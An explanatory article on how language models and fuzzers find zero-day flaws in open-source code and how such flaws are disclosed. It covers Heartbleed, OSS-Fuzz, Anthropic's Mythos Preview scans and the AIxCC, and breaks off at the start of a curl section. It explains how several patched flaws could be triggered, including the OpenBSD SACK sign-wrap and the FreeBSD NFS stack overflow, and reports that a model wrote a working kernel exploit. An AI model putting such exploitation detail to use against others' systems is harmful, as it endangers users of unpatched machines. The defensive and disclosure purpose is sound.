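# Zero-day vulnerabilities found by AI in open-source libraries, and how to report them

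## Vulnerabilities, zero-days and the usual way to report them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that an attacker can use to break a security property, for instance to read private data or run commands on someone else's machine. A zero-day vulnerability, or zero-day, is one that the software's maintainers don't know about yet. For decades people found zero-days by reading code or running automated tests against it. Since 2024, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have also found them, including some in open-source software that much of the internet depends on. Someone then has to tell the people who can fix the code, preferably before an attacker finds the flaw. Software developers had customs for doing this long before language models.

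### Why one flaw reaches thousands of products

A library is ready-made code that other programs call to do a particular job, such as encrypting a connection or unpacking an image. If the library is open source, anyone may read the code, copy it and build it into a product. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what goes into it and fix its faults. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, it would be difficult or impossible to name a website or piece of software in daily use that does not rely on open-source code.

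OpenSSL shows how far a single library can spread. It implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, and in 2014 it was the default encryption library on Android. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) surveyed the products that one faulty version had made vulnerable. These included web servers, mail servers, databases and VPN software, and internet scans found more than 70 further models of devices and software packages. The makers of these products had not written the faulty code, but each had to obtain the corrected version and pass it on. OpenSSL itself had no full-time developers at the time, and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020).

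### Heartbleed, a memory error

The flaw in that version was Heartbleed, which became public on 7 April 2014. It was in the heartbeat, a minor feature of TLS that lets either computer on a connection check whether the other is still there.

1. One computer sends a short piece of data, together with a number that states how long the data is.
2. The other computer holds the message in memory and prepares to send the same data back.
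3. To build the reply, OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the number stated. It never compared the number with the amount of data that had actually arrived.
4. If the number was too large, the copy ran past the end of the data and picked up whatever lay next in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes, and the reply carried all of it to the other side.

The adjacent memory could contain a password, someone's email or the server's private key, which lets an attacker impersonate the site. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm and one of Heartbleed's two discoverers, attacked its own services as a test and reported on its website *The Heartbleed Bug* that it obtained all of these without leaving a trace. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable.

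Heartbleed is a memory error, a type of bug in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has set aside, or uses memory it has already released. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, an analysis from the US standards agency NIST, traces the failure as a chain. A missing check let a wrong length through, which made the program copy data from beyond the intended memory and expose private data. OpenSSL only had to fix the start of that chain, which it did by adding a check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its contents.

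Code with a logic flaw runs without crashing and stays within its own memory, but permits something its specification forbids. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, a list of advisories for one release series, includes an example from January 2026. OpenSSL comes with a command-line tool that can sign a file so that a recipient can check that nobody has altered it. With certain signature algorithms, the tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of the file and reported success. People who both signed and verified larger files this way could believe the whole file was protected, even though an attacker could change everything after the first 16 megabytes undetected.

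### Bugs, exploits and n-days

Any programming error is a bug. A bug is also a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it and gain something by it, and each project's maintainers decide which bugs qualify. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* excludes, among other things, attacks that rely on measuring a machine's power consumption and errors that only crash the command-line tool.

A proof of concept is an input or procedure that triggers a vulnerability, showing that it is real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models have achieved in this field, uses the term "proof of vulnerability" instead. An exploit uses the vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal, and some proofs of concept are much closer to a usable exploit than others. A researcher at GitHub wrote a proof of concept for a flaw in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, but it took 12 hours to run,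 which made a real attack unrealistic, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. With Heartbleed, a proof of concept was already nearly an exploit, because the message that triggered the error also brought back the stolen data.

A zero-day stops being one when the maintainers learn of it. Once it is public it becomes an n-day, a known flaw that many machines still have because nobody has updated them. Heartbleed was a zero-day for two years, from the release of OpenSSL 1.0.1 in March 2012 until Google told the project on 1 April 2014. Nobody can be sure whether attackers used it during those years, because an attack left nothing unusual in a server's logs. Durumeric and colleagues checked network traffic recorded at four sites and found no sign of attacks before the flaw became public. They saw the first attempts less than 24 hours afterwards, and eventually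 attempts from almost 700 sources.

### What fuzzing finds and what it misses

Google and Codenomicon discovered Heartbleed independently, within two weeks of each other. Google found it by reading the source code and Codenomicon by fuzzing, according to a message archived by Openwall (2015).

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach something new and vary those further. Crashes alone are a poor signal of memory errors, because a program that reads slightly past the end of a buffer usually gets whatever data is stored there and keeps running, as happened with Heartbleed. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it makes an invalid memory access. The most common one, AddressSanitizer, makes a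 program roughly 1.8 times slower, which is tolerable even over millions of runs.

In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Hanno Böck (2015) tried this combination on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. He wrote a small program in which two copies of the library talk to each other, and let a general-purpose fuzzer alter the first message. After about six hours, AddressSanitizer reported the invalid read. Böck tried not to use what he knew about Heartbleed, but he ran the test a year later with better tools. He doubts that the same fuzzer could have found the flaw so easily in early 2014.

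Google has since launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. In the eight years to November 2024, it helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024).

Fuzzing still misses many vulnerabilities. A fuzzer tests only the code that someone has connected to it with a fuzz target, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the library. GStreamer, a widely used media library, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had two active fuzzers, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they covered about 19% of its code. A fuzzer can also run a faulty line without triggering the error. In an example from GitHub, a division by zero occurs only when a certain field equals 4,312, and a fuzzer missed it although it ran the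 function 1,910 times. Some flaws need very large inputs. One in the library libxml2 requires more than two gigabytes, whereas a popular fuzzer stops at one megabyte by default. Others take seconds or hours to appear, but a fuzzer typically allows each input a few milliseconds.

Cryptographic code is often hard to test with a fuzzer that looks for new paths, because programmers write it to take the same path whatever the data. They do this because differences in timing could reveal a key. When the Fuzzing Project tested OpenSSL's code for message authentication, the fuzzer found only two paths, where dozens would be normal within seconds.

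Logic flaws are the largest gap in what fuzzing catches, since they neither crash the program nor trigger a sanitizer. A tester can sometimes detect them another way, for example by checking a calculation against a known correct result, but somebody has to write down that result first. Google reports that OSS-Fuzz caught an arithmetic error in OpenSSL that was not a memory error. An ordinary fuzzer would have missed the flaw in the signing tool that ignored everything after 16 megabytes, both because the input was too big and because the tool reported success.

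### From private report to installed update

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the maintainers privately, then publishes after a fix or a deadline. In between there is usually an embargo, a period in which those who know of the vulnerability agree to keep it secret. The disclosure of Heartbleed went through all these stages, though not very smoothly, and OpenSSL has since put its procedure in writing.

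The finder decides whom to tell, and when. Neel Mehta, a Google engineer, found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014. Google patched its own servers that day and told OpenSSL on 1 April, one day after the internet company Cloudflare had heard of it. Codenomicon, which also found the bug, reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL now asks finders to report each issue in a separate email to a dedicated security address.

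Next, the maintainers triage the report, which means checking the finding, removing duplicates and rating its severity (how much harm the vulnerability allows). At OpenSSL, a security response team decides the rating, which then determines how long the flaw stays secret.

| Severity | Typical case at OpenSSL | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Common configurations, and attacks are likely to work: server memory leaks, private keys are at risk, or an attacker can run code | Private; new release of all supported versions as soon as possible |
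| High | Less common configurations, or attacks are less likely to work | Private, for a month at most where OpenSSL controls the timing |
| Moderate | The attacker can only crash or stall a program, or the protocol is little used | Generally private until the next scheduled release |
| Low | Only the command-line tool is affected, or an attack needs several unlikely conditions | Fixed in public, then included in the next scheduled release |

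*Address some of the issues with the security policy* (Mráz, 2026) summarised a June 2026 revision that treated issues at the lowest level, Low, like Moderate ones by default.

Many other organisations rate severity with CVSS, a formula that gives a score from 0 to 10. OpenSSL doesn't use it because it says the score reflects neither how widely the library is used nor how likely the affected configuration is. The two methods can disagree. For example, Heartbleed, which let attackers read server memory, has a CVSS score of 7.5, one band below critical, but OpenSSL's first example of a Critical issue is a significant leak of server memory.

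The maintainers also write the fix or accept one from the finder, set the release date, and choose whom to warn in advance. Most sites get OpenSSL from the supplier of their operating system, so warning suppliers early lets them have the update ready. But OpenSSL conceded in its *Security Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020) that every additional recipient raises the chance of a leak. For flaws rated above Low severity, the project now usually sends details and patches to selected suppliers about two weeks before release. When Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014, Red Hat, Debian and a few others had less than a day's notice. Ubuntu and Cisco learned of it at the same time as everyone else, because OpenSSL had decided to release at once when it heard that two groups had found the flaw.

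The maintainers publish an advisory with the release, describing the flaw, its effects and the affected versions. A CVE record is a public entry that gives the vulnerability a standard identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Many organisations can issue these records, including software companies and projects for their own code, and third parties such as programmes that pay for reports. Heartbleed briefly had two identifiers, one for each discovery, before CVE-2014-0160 became the standard one. OpenSSL does not issue CVE records for problems it considers outside its threat model.

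Whoever runs the software decides when to install the fix, and this last step is the slowest. All but five of the 100 most popular websites had installed the Heartbleed fix within a day. But patching levelled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after publication, 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. Sites also needed new certificates with new private keys, since an attacker might already have the old key. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement pointless.

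By common convention, maintainers have 90 days from the private report to release a fix, after which the finder may publish the details. Individual programmes depart from this. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software companies, allows 120 days, and OpenSSL wants its own embargoes to last "days and weeks, not months or years".

### The arrival of language models

Language models entered this process through fuzzing. Google started using them in August 2023 to extend the reach of OSS-Fuzz, The Hacker News (2024) reported, and in November 2024 announced 26 vulnerabilities found with fuzz targets that a model had written or improved. One was in OpenSSL, where Google thinks it had probably been present for two decades. The chronology in Lbath and colleagues' survey starts with this kind of work in early 2024, when models mostly carried out single steps in pipelines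 that people had designed, such as writing a fuzz target or drafting a fix. The first agents, systems in which the model plans and runs the whole search, appeared later that year and included Google's Big Sleep. According to the survey, agents began finding and confirming vulnerabilities in a given target without human intervention in June 2025, or in August if only results with checkable details count.

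## How a language model searches source code for flaws

A language model can read code and describe an error in it, but a large project has more code than a model can take in at once, and a convincing description may still be wrong. The model is therefore run inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, divides the work, chooses what code it reads, and tests and filters its findings. Some scaffolds test findings with a fuzzer, some let the model run the project's code itself, and others put each finding through a series of further checks.

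### Writing test programs for a fuzzer

Google's OSS-Fuzz team used a language model only to write fuzz targets, which people used to write by hand. In an early trial on tinyxml2, a library for reading XML files, the model's targets covered most of the code. Google (2023) estimated that doing the same work by hand would take at least a day, and repeating it for all of OSS-Fuzz would take several years.

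The process copies the way a developer works. The scaffold asks the model to write a fuzz target and gives it the source code of one function, with examples of code that calls it. If the target doesn't compile, the scaffold sends back the error messages and asks for a correction. Once the target compiles, the scaffold runs it briefly, because a target that crashes at once is probably faulty itself. One target for the database SQLite tried to open data in a table that did not exist, and the model fixed it by adding a command that creates the table. The scaffold then runs working targets for much longer, and the model looks for the cause of any crash.

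A crash inside a library can be caused by a mistake in the fuzz target. In one of Google's examples, the sanitizer stopped the program inside the compression library Snappy because the fuzz target had released data that Snappy still needed. The model correctly attributed the crash to the target. In August 2023, the model could only draft targets and correct compilation errors. By November 2024, it handled all of these steps, including attributing crashes, and Google counted 272 C and C++ projects in which the model's targets had reached new code.

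In the 2023 trial, a generated target rediscovered a known OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2022-3602, in code that no fuzzer had covered before. A year later, another target found CVE-2024-9143, a previously unknown memory error in low-level functions for certain elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind much of modern encryption. If the polynomial that defines such a curve's arithmetic was invalid, the functions could read or write past the end of an array. Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL (2024) published an advisory and a fix a month later. It rated the severity Low because every protocol it knew of either accepts only standard curves or uses an encoding that cannot represent the invalid values.

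New targets can also find flaws in code that has already been fuzzed. Google's system found a vulnerability in cJSON, a library for handling JSON data, in a function that already had a human-written target.

In newer work, the model also chooses which code the fuzzer should test most. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that combines several network connections into one. The code could send a copy of a packet over every connection and release the original after the last. If another part of the kernel added a connection during this process, the code could treat two connections as the last and use the packet again after releasing it. Different timings reached no new code, so fuzzers did not prioritize them. An agent recognized that the functions for sending packets and for changing connections were related,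 and had the fuzzer run them more often. The flaw had gone undetected through four years of continuous fuzzing and several code reviews. With the help of language models, the team found about 200 distinct crashes in the kernel, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE identifiers so far.

### One agent that reads, runs and debugs

An agent can also search without a fuzzer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the scaffold that the AI company Anthropic used with Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations in April 2026. The scaffold is simple:

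1. It starts a container, a closed software environment with no connection to the internet or other systems, which holds the source code and a working copy of the program.
2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. One that processes raw data from the internet or checks users' identities gets a 5.
3. A separate agent starts on each file, beginning with the highest ranks. Its prompt amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
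4. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a possible error and runs the program to test it. It can add debugging code or use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory, and it repeats this as often as necessary.
5. The agent either concludes that there is no flaw or writes up a finding, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.
6. Another agent receives the finding and checks whether it is "real and interesting".

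Giving each agent its own file lets many work in parallel and makes them less likely to all find the same flaw. The ranking only sets the order of the search, so a flaw in a file ranked too low turns up late, or not at all if the money runs out first. The reviewing agent is there mainly to remove findings that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

An agent that reads source code can find flaws that fuzzers miss, such as one in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video. FFmpeg divides each frame of a common video format into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 in this table marks a part that belongs to no slice. But the slice counter had no upper limit, so a frame with 65,536 slices contained one numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistook an empty position for part of that slice and wrote outside its memory. Ordinary videos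 have only a handful of slices per frame, and fuzzers had missed the flaw for 16 years, but the unlimited counter and the special value are both visible in the source code. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with the flaw beyond crashing the program.

The search focused on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. To confirm a logic flaw, the agent first has to work out what the program should have done.

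Bajaj and colleagues divided the work differently when they searched the kernel of Apple's operating systems. They gave the agents combinations of a module and a type of error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and tested the findings on a kernel with a built-in sanitizer. One flaw was a reversed comparison. According to a comment in the code, the kernel should reuse a block of memory if it was large enough, but the code reused it when it was too small. The error is easy to see when looking at the right line, but a fuzzer would have needed a target that varied several sizes at once. In the researchers' experience, agents do better with separate steps for studying the program, choosing types of error, forming hypotheses and testing them than with a single request to find flaws.

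### Filtering candidates in stages

Starting an agent on every file becomes expensive when the aim is to watch thousands of projects. TitanCA, a system from Singapore Management University and Singapore's government technology agency, checks functions as developers change them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe four modules:

- The Matcher compares a function with a database of known vulnerable functions. A language model then checks whether a close match contains the same error or only looks similar. A confirmed match skips the remaining modules.
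- The Filter examines all other functions. It is a model that the team trained to give reasons for its verdict, and it flags a function only if its confidence exceeds a threshold.
- The Inspector holds a mock trial of whatever the Filter flags. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it as its author, a third summarises the arguments and a fourth gives the verdict.
- The Adapter retrains the models on false alarms from a particular organisation. The team leaves it out when scanning open-source projects.

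The team arrived at this order by trial and error. It first trained a single model for the whole task, which produced too many false alarms to handle. Later it ran the Filter and the Inspector side by side, which wasted money because the Inspector calls a model several times for each function. Running the cheap Filter first cut the cost substantially. By March 2026 TitanCA had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories, and developers had confirmed and fixed 203 vulnerabilities, 118 of them with published CVE records. TitanCA's main weakness is that it judges one function at a time, although many errors depend on how functions interact. The team began extending it beyond single functions in March 2026.

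The AI Cyber Challenge brought fuzzers, agents and filters together. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on code from real open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the seven ran two kinds of search side by side.

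One search relied on fuzzers, and models usually wrote scripts to generate promising inputs for them. In the other, models and conventional analysis tools listed suspicious places in the code, and a filter removed weak candidates. The team Theori used the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words as a measure of confidence that took little compute, while two other teams let several tools and models vote. An agent then tried to write an input that triggered the flaw. Three teams split this task between an agent that got the program to reach the suspicious line and another that made it fail there. If an input didn't trigger the flaw, a fuzzer could vary it until one did. Some systems also gave the agents information about which code the fuzzers had reached.

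Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 25.

To see what the models added, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same code. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. For 15 of these, the system had to search only a recent code change, so the models helped most when the search was already narrowed. They also did well on flaws that required input in a complicated format or encoding.

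The final scores are a poor guide to which search method works best, because reliability accounted for most of the differences. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. The second- and third-placed systems competed well at first but then largely stopped scoring, probably because the network tool Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space. Some systems also discarded valid proofs of concept because they ran each input only once, and one flaw caused a crash only on the second run.

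### Why one search is not enough

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured this on ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. He had already found a flaw there by hand, CVE-2025-37778, in which the server could use a logged-in user's record after releasing it from memory. He gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw, told it to look for this type of memory error, and repeated the request 100 times. The model had no scaffold and could not run anything.

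The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66. Another 28 reports were false alarms. These figures add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, never found it.

Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands the server accepts. In another 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw only once. But another answer described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, now CVE-2025-37899. Two connections can share one login session. When one logged off, the server released the user's record even if the other connection was still using it. Heelan put the ratio of useful results to noise at about 1 to 50.

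At these rates, a single search that finds nothing proves little. If a run has probability *p* of finding a flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 8%, ten runs have a 57% chance of success, and it takes 28 to reach 90%. Those 28 runs would also produce about eight false alarms at o3's false-alarm rate. At 1%, a 90% chance takes about 230 runs. These are rough estimates, particularly the last, which is based on a single hit.

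Newer models also vary from run to run. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten models the files containing known flaws and had each model search them four times under identical conditions. In 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one of the four attempts.

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of a model and an agent program twice each on the same web software. On average, one run found between 68% and 91% of what the same combination found in both runs together. These figures are less impressive than they look, because with only two runs the average can't fall below 50%. A third run would probably have found more.

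### What a finding costs

In Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 per run on average. The run that found the most serious flaw, which lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, cost under $50.

The $50 figure is accurate but misleading, as Carlini and colleagues point out, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A team looking for this flaw with $50 could have paid for two or three average runs and would very probably have found nothing. If the search had found only this flaw, the flaw would have cost the full $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, most of them less serious, so the average cost was several hundred dollars per finding. For FFmpeg, several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important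 vulnerabilities. None of these figures appears to include the wages of the people who built the scaffold and checked the results.

DARPA put the average cost per task in its AI Cyber Challenge at about $152 and compared this with the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the $152 as the cost of one successful submission. A submission could be a proof of concept, a patch, a verdict on someone else's finding or a bundle of these, so one flaw could lead to several submissions. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA counted 54 planted and 18 real flaws, which makes the average about $5,000 per flaw, although the money also paid for the patches.

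Galea Curmi and Wilde report much lower costs, from about one cent to $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability. They searched a single web application, which was probably an easier target than an operating system whose developers have audited it for decades. Their calculation also counts a flaw twice if it turned up in both runs, and it omits the cost of independent review and testing.

Checking a model's findings can easily cost more than the search itself. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* argues that a model that needs ten runs is still worth using if each run costs a tenth as much. That is true of the model's bill, but someone also has to rule out the false alarms from all ten runs.

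### How much depends on the model

The more a scaffold does, the less capable the model has to be. SC Media reported that all 26 vulnerabilities Google announced in 2024 came from fuzz targets written by code-bison, an early code-writing model. The model only had to write a working test program, while the fuzzer generated inputs and the sanitizer detected the errors they triggered.

The question is more contentious for agents that look for flaws themselves. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Fort (2026) argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort works for AISLE, which sells such a system. Small, freely available models had reproduced much of the analysis behind Anthropic's best-known findings, but they had been given the relevant code, which removed most of the search. AISLE then built a simple scanner that goes through a whole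 codebase without such hints. In *System Over Model*, the company reports that it detected one of Anthropic's FreeBSD findings with very small models, and also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. This is better evidence for Fort's argument, though it doesn't show that small models find as much as large ones.

Anthropic's own tests suggest that some models find flaws better than others. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the crashes from 1 to 5. The two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases and grade 2 in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at these two grades and took full control of the program in ten cases, which neither older model did. Such leads may not last long, however. Lbath and colleagues found that models with downloadable weights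 took months to match the autonomy of earlier leading systems in finding and confirming flaws.

*HoF-Bench* describes discovery as a systems problem, but all ten of its models used the same scaffold, so it cannot show how much a different scaffold would change the results. Galea Curmi and Wilde varied the scaffold. Their agents read about 150 files of a program that passes requests between applications and language models, but were not allowed to run it. Another model reviewed the findings, and a proof of concept had to confirm them. For four models, they compared a short prompt with a detailed one that listed types of flaw and common causes of false alarms. They then added a map of which functions call each other and where outside data enters. The table shows the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run.

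| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The middle column shows that most of the improvement came from the detailed prompt, and that adding the map helped only Gemma, the smallest model. Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasise the difference between the first and last columns, which is large for the weaker models and zero for GPT-5.5, but that comparison changes the prompt and the map together.

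The prompt alone more than doubled GLM-5.1's result and brought it close to GPT-5.5's. It also raised the cost of a run from about $13 to $71, so part of the gain may come from the model doing more work. Gemma's best result was still less than a third of what GPT-5.5 found with the short prompt. A better scaffold can therefore make up for a moderate difference between models, but not for a large one in this test. With two runs per setting and a single codebase, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

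The wider comparison of 24 combinations is harder to interpret because different models used different agent programs, but it does show how little their results overlapped. Together, the combinations found 265 vulnerabilities. The most productive combination, which used GLM-5.3, found 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 of the 265 were found by only one combination.

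## Flaws found in networking code: curl, OpenBSD and FreeBSD

Networking code processes data from untrusted senders, so attackers may be able to trigger an error in it from anywhere on the internet. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, two free operating systems used on servers and firewalls. When the same model scanned curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, curl's developers accepted only one finding as a vulnerability, and they considered it minor.

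### OpenBSD: a number both too low and too high

The OpenBSD flaw is in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic relies on to arrive complete and in order. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Originally, a receiver could only acknowledge everything up to a certain point. If packet 3 of 10 was lost, the sender had to resend packets 3 to 10, even if 4 to 10 had arrived. Selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, so the sender only has to resend what is missing. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

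As Carlini and colleagues explain, OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one entry, for bytes 11 to 14. The kernel, the core of the operating system, updated the list as follows when a new range arrived:

1. It checked that the end of the range was within the data it was currently sending. It did not check the start.
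2. It shrank or deleted every gap that the range covered.
3. If the range started beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far, there had to be a new gap in front of it. The kernel attached an entry for this gap to the last entry in the list.

The missing check on the start of the range usually does no harm, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. But if the kernel deletes the only gap and then tries to add a new one, there is no last entry to attach it to, so the kernel writes to an invalid address and crashes. Normally, a single range can't cause both steps. It has to start at or before the gap's first byte to delete the gap, but after the highest acknowledged byte, which always lies beyond the existing gap, to add a new one.

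The impossible case could occur because of how OpenBSD compared positions. TCP's position numbers have 32 bits, so they start again at 0 after 4,294,967,295, and byte 5 may come after byte 4,294,967,290. To allow for this, OpenBSD subtracted the second position from the first and read the result as a signed 32-bit number, which can only hold values from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. If the result was negative, OpenBSD treated the first position as earlier. This works as long as the two positions are less than 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) apart, as genuine positions always are.

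Suppose the only gap starts at byte 1000 and the highest acknowledged byte is 2000. An attacker sends a range that starts at 2³¹ + 1500.

| Start compared with | True difference | Read as a signed 32-bit number | Start counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 2³¹ + 500 | −2³¹ + 500 | before 1000 |
| 2000 | 2³¹ − 500 | 2³¹ − 500 | after 2000 |

The difference from 1000 is slightly too large for a signed 32-bit number, so it wraps round and becomes negative. The difference from 2000 still fits and stays positive. The kernel therefore deletes the gap and then tries to attach a new one to an empty list. In this example, only 1,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible starts pass both comparisons, so random testing would rarely hit one.

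The flaw let anyone repeatedly crash an OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections, but it did not expose any data. OpenBSD (2026) released a patch on 25 March for "TCP packets with invalid SACK options". According to Heise's *OpenBSD 7.9*, the fix took three lines and OpenBSD classed it as a reliability fix, which led the German news site to ask whether the flaw was as dramatic as Anthropic had made it sound. The question is fair, since OpenSSL usually rates a flaw that can only crash a program as Moderate. But this flaw crashes the whole machine, which is serious for a firewall or a server. It is also better evidence of the model's ability than its severity suggests, because finding it meant combining a missing check, a mistake in the handling of the list and a property of the arithmetic, in a system known for its security.

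### FreeBSD: 400 bytes in a space for 96

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is simpler and more serious. It affected the server for NFS, a protocol that lets a computer use files on another machine as if they were stored locally. The server runs inside the kernel, so an error there can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Clients can identify themselves to the server with a method called RPCSEC_GSS. To check such a request, the kernel set aside 128 bytes of memory, filled the first 32 with header fields and copied data from the client's message into the remaining 96. But it allowed up to 400 bytes of data, so as many as 304 could run past the end of the buffer. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, the kernel copied the data before it had verified the message.

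The buffer was on the stack, where a program also keeps the address at which it will continue once the current function has finished. Whoever overwrites that address can decide what the machine does next. Two common protections against this did not apply:

- A compiler can place a check value, called a canary, on the stack and stop the program if it has changed. FreeBSD used a setting that adds canaries only to functions with character arrays. The programmers had declared this buffer as an array of 32 integers, so it got none.
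- Many systems load the kernel at a random address, so that an attacker can't predict where any piece of code will be. FreeBSD did not.

Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the overflow after reading the source code, because they would have expected a canary to stop an attack. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit without human help, which showed that no protection blocked the attack.

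The FreeBSD developer markj (2026) fixed the flaw in *rpcsec_gss* by checking the length before the copy. FreeBSD (2026) listed all supported versions as affected in its advisory of 26 March and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic".

Accounts differ on whether an attacker had to log in. Carlini and colleagues write that anyone on the internet could take over a machine running NFS, and FreeBSD developer markj also refers to an unauthenticated user. The official description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation*, states that a client can trigger the overflow without logging in, but it refers to "an authenticated user" running code in the kernel. This is probably a mistake, because the kernel copied the packet data before verifying the packet, and markj describes the attack differently. The official description also includes a condition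 that Carlini and colleagues do not mention: the kernel was vulnerable only while the kgssapi.ko module was loaded, so not every FreeBSD machine running NFS was at risk.

### Similar flaws in nginx, dnsmasq and libssh2

Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of findings that no longer need to stay secret, each with a one-line description. It includes flaws in three other programs that many networks depend on:

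- nginx is a web server. When a client asked it to copy or move a file and the header naming the destination was too short, nginx could write past the end of a buffer (CVE-2026-27654, high severity). This required a particular setting in the server's configuration.
- dnsmasq assigns addresses and answers name lookups on local networks. An oversized client identifier in an IPv6 address request could overflow a buffer in a helper program with special privileges (CVE-2026-4892, high). In a separate flaw, part of a signed name record could send dnsmasq into an endless loop (CVE-2026-4890, medium).
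- libssh2 is a library for encrypted logins and file transfers. A server could send a status message whose length caused the library to release the same memory twice (CVE-2026-66032, high).

All of these flaws except the endless loop involve data whose length the other computer chooses, as Heartbleed did. The OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws also began when the code failed to properly check a number from outside. Many of the affected features, such as moving files on a web server, are less commonly used and probably get less testing than ordinary page requests. Anthropic searched mainly for memory errors, so the list can't show how common such errors are compared with other kinds.

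### The first AI findings in curl

curl is both a command-line tool and a library, libcurl, and supports 28 types of web address. It has more than 20 billion installations, in phones, cars and televisions among other things, and consists of about 176,000 lines of C. Its developers had long used the strictest compiler warnings, several conventional code analysers and continuous fuzzing.

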